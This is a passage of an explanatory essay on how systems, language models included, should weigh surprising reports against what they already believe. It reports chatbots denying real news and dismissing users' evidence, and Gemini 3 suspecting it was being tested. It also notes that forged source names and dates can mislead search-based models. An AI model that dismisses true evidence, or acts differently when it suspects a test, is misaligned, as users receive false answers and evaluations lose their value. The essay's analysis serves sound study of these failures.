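An officer who thinks a warning is as likely to be false as true should refuse to launch on it but still tell the leadership. Petrov recalled putting the odds at 50-50, but he reported a malfunction. That would make sense if he feared that his superiors might act rashly, because passing on a false warning would then be more dangerous.

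Likewise, a captain who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the position is false should stop relying on it near the rocks but can keep using it in the open sea. Without the radar, doubting a true position near the rocks would also be dangerous, so the captain should require a higher chance of error before abandoning it. Doubting a true warning can also be ruinous, as it was in 1941 and 1973.

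### Models that denied real events

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When WIRED asked ChatGPT about the capture a few hours later, it answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also denied the capture and suggested the user had seen misinformation. Claude and Google's model did not make this mistake, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

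An early training cutoff cannot fully explain these answers. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when the Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computation on it. The system should have checked a suspicious question more carefully.

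Some models also insist on the wrong date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3, trained on data up to 2024, accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year was 2025. The model accepted the date once it had access to live information. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user quotes the earlier model as citing its "internal system clock", although a language model has no clock of its own.

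Live information does not always convince a model that a surprising report is true. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) quotes reasoning from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro, even after web searches, took news of a second Trump term for "alternate reality or satire" and suspected that somebody was testing it. The post reports that the model still nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after wasting much effort. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), describes the model editing a factual newsletter as though it were fiction, partly because it did not believe that GPT-5 existed.

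The reasoning in these cases is not absurd, because if the year really were 2024, a page of news from 2026 would have to be fiction, a prediction or a test. But the model fails to consider that time has passed since its training, which has a high prior probability because it is true of every model in public use. The passage of time also explains all the strange pages at once, whereas the satire theory requires many unrelated websites to have invented the same story. Claude Mythos 5 made the same mistake when it took a correct date in 2026 as proof of a staged environment.

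Telling a model the date may correct the year it names without correcting everything that depends on the year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year models treat as current in two ways. They asked models to name the year, and they gave them openings such as "In 2020 there" and checked whether the next verb was in the past tense. A system prompt with a new year changed the year the models named in 94.6 per cent of cases, but changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7 per cent. However, the study used fairly small models, and verb tenses may have little influence on how a model judges news.

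Models can also be wrong about where their own knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) used questions about dated events to estimate that Grok-4's training data ran until late 2024, but the model itself gave November 2023 as its cutoff. Such a model may treat events it has learned about as if they were still in the future.

### How often it happens

Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots deny real events in ordinary use. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower question. They collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models had not learned about and had judged false from memory, then gave the models correct evidence. In a separate test, they gave the models false evidence against claims that the models had judged correctly.

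| Model | True news still rejected after correct evidence | Confident, correct verdicts abandoned after false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

Llama 3 8B looks excellent in the first column, but the second column suggests that it accepted almost anything it was given. No model did well in both. The first column covers only news that the models had already rejected, so it overstates how often they would reject news in general. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

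Studies of fact-checking without this selection disagree about whether models do worse on recent claims. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on claims from before 2024 to 49 per cent on the newest ones. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that GPT-4o still performed well on claims made after its training data ended. The two studies used different claims, and recent claims may be harder for reasons other than their date.

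### Whether searching cures it

Search helps considerably, but models that find the right page often rely on a different one. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, asked 13 models 144 questions about facts that change. Searching raised the accuracy of the best model, GPT-5.4, from 49 to 70 per cent.

To find out why the two best models still got some questions wrong, Hu and colleagues reran those questions. They first supplied only the pages that contained the answer, then added the other pages from the search. Most often, the models answered correctly in the first rerun and failed in the second, so conflicting pages had misled them.

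Another experiment varied the misleading pages. GPT-5.4 mini answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly with only the right pages and 65 per cent when the researchers added outdated ones. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent when they also added pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. It fell to 43 per cent when they added old news under a new date and pages with invented facts, and to 34 per cent when they also hid the web addresses.

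The models relied heavily on labels such as source names and dates. Swapping the source names of true and false pages cut accuracy by 24 percentage points, and swapping their dates cut it by 7. A forger who copies a trusted name and today's date could therefore mislead a search-based system, much as a spoofer misleads a GNSS receiver.

### A document against a memory

Experiments on how models weigh a document against what they learned in training have produced very different results. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single document 94 to 100 per cent of the time, regardless of their confidence in what they had learned. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on memory when a passage was less plausible. The task explains part of the difference, since a model told to answer from a document has less reason to question it than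 one asked whether a claim is true.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that the strongest and most consistent predictor of a document failing to persuade a model was that the fact in question changes over time. This is the most worrying result, because these are the facts on which a new document is most likely to be right and the model's memory wrong.

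Newer models can set their memory aside more easily. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told models to grade answers against a reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The task was to follow the reference even when it was false. GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by up to 49 percentage points, but GPT-5's fell by less than 3. A version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering lost up to 14 points, while the version that doesn't lost up to 49. A model that can follow any document on request still has to work out when a document should override its memory.

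### Holding off

A system can also put off the decision. If holding off costs $C_w$, it is better than both accepting and rejecting when

$$\frac{C_w}{C_{miss}} < p < 1 - \frac{C_w}{C_{fa}}$$

For example, suppose accepting a false report carries a loss of 50, rejecting a true one a loss of 10, and holding off a loss of 2. The system should accept the report if $p$, the probability that it is false, is below 4 per cent, reject it if $p$ is above 80 per cent, and hold off in between. Without the option to hold off, it would have to reject every report with $p$ above about 17 per cent.

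Machine-learning researchers use the term selective prediction for letting a model decline to answer when its confidence is low. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed that an image classifier could keep its error rate to 2 per cent by answering only about 60 per cent of the time. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five. The method depends on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong, and with unfamiliar inputs it often isn't.

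Kim and colleagues' results show how much it can help to choose carefully which cases to give a model. Their program bibtex-updater looks up references in databases and left 14 per cent of them undecided. It caught 99 per cent of the bad references among those it decided, but only 82 per cent of all bad references if undecided ones counted as genuine. Passing the undecided references to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the overall figure to 99 per cent, with 3.7 per cent of genuine references wrongly flagged. The team developed the program alongside the benchmark, so it may do worse elsewhere.

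Waiting helps if the competing scenarios would lead to different later events and the delay would do little harm. Chatbots can at least suspend judgment. Anthropic's *System Prompts for Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) says that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after June 2026 that it cannot check, and that it suggests a web search. Suspending judgment makes the answer less useful, however. When Kim and colleagues reminded models when their training data ended, the models wrongly flagged fewer recent papers, but mostly because they declined to judge them.

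Developers can also supply the missing news. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in Claude Opus 5's system prompt about the temporary suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026, with an instruction not to deny it. This works only for events the developer thinks to include.

Before **asking for an independent reference**, a model needs to know something about what that reference covers. When Sonnet 4.6 could search databases freely, it wrongly flagged 43 per cent of genuine citations. Kim and colleagues found that models searching this way tended to flag a citation as soon as one search returned no match, although the database may not list the paper. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with web search judged only 38 per cent of citations correctly on average. The best model caught all 50 bad citations but also rejected 44 of the 50 genuine ones.

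A system may also reject the sources used to check a report. In *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, Coleman (2026) writes that Microsoft's Copilot still called the capture fake news after he gave it links and screenshots from news organisations. This is one user's account, but it shows why another source helps little if the system explains away every source in the same way.

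Telling a model to assess each document before answering has mixed effects. In Hu and colleagues' test with forged pages and visible addresses, this instruction raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43 to 58 per cent but lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 35 to 20 per cent.

**Falling back to a safe mode** only works if the system has a state that is safe without the input it doubts. A car can often pull over and a ship can sometimes anchor, but an aircraft has to keep flying. An adversary may also want to trigger the safe mode. Someone who cannot steer ships onto rocks could still close a port by sending every ship position data that triggers its safe mode.

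Even a sensible fallback can fail if many machines use it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars encountered thousands of dead traffic lights. The company said that the cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes sent confirmation requests to remote staff. They sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

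Passing a surprising report to a person requires someone who has the time and attention to check it, and information that the system lacks. Frequent false alarms use up that time and attention. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms in one month from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients. They examined about 12,700 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89 per cent of them false.

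People respond less often to alarms that are usually false. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, about 90 per cent of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were right. Someone who did this with the detector at the start of this section would check about one alarm in 100 and miss nearly all the false readings it had caught. Some pilots go further and switch off terrain warnings after repeated false ones.

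Rarity also makes people worse at searching. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of them when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. A reviewer who sees mostly genuine inputs may miss a false one even while looking at it. Sending reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases would help with both problems. Each case should come with evidence the reviewer can check independently of the system's verdict.
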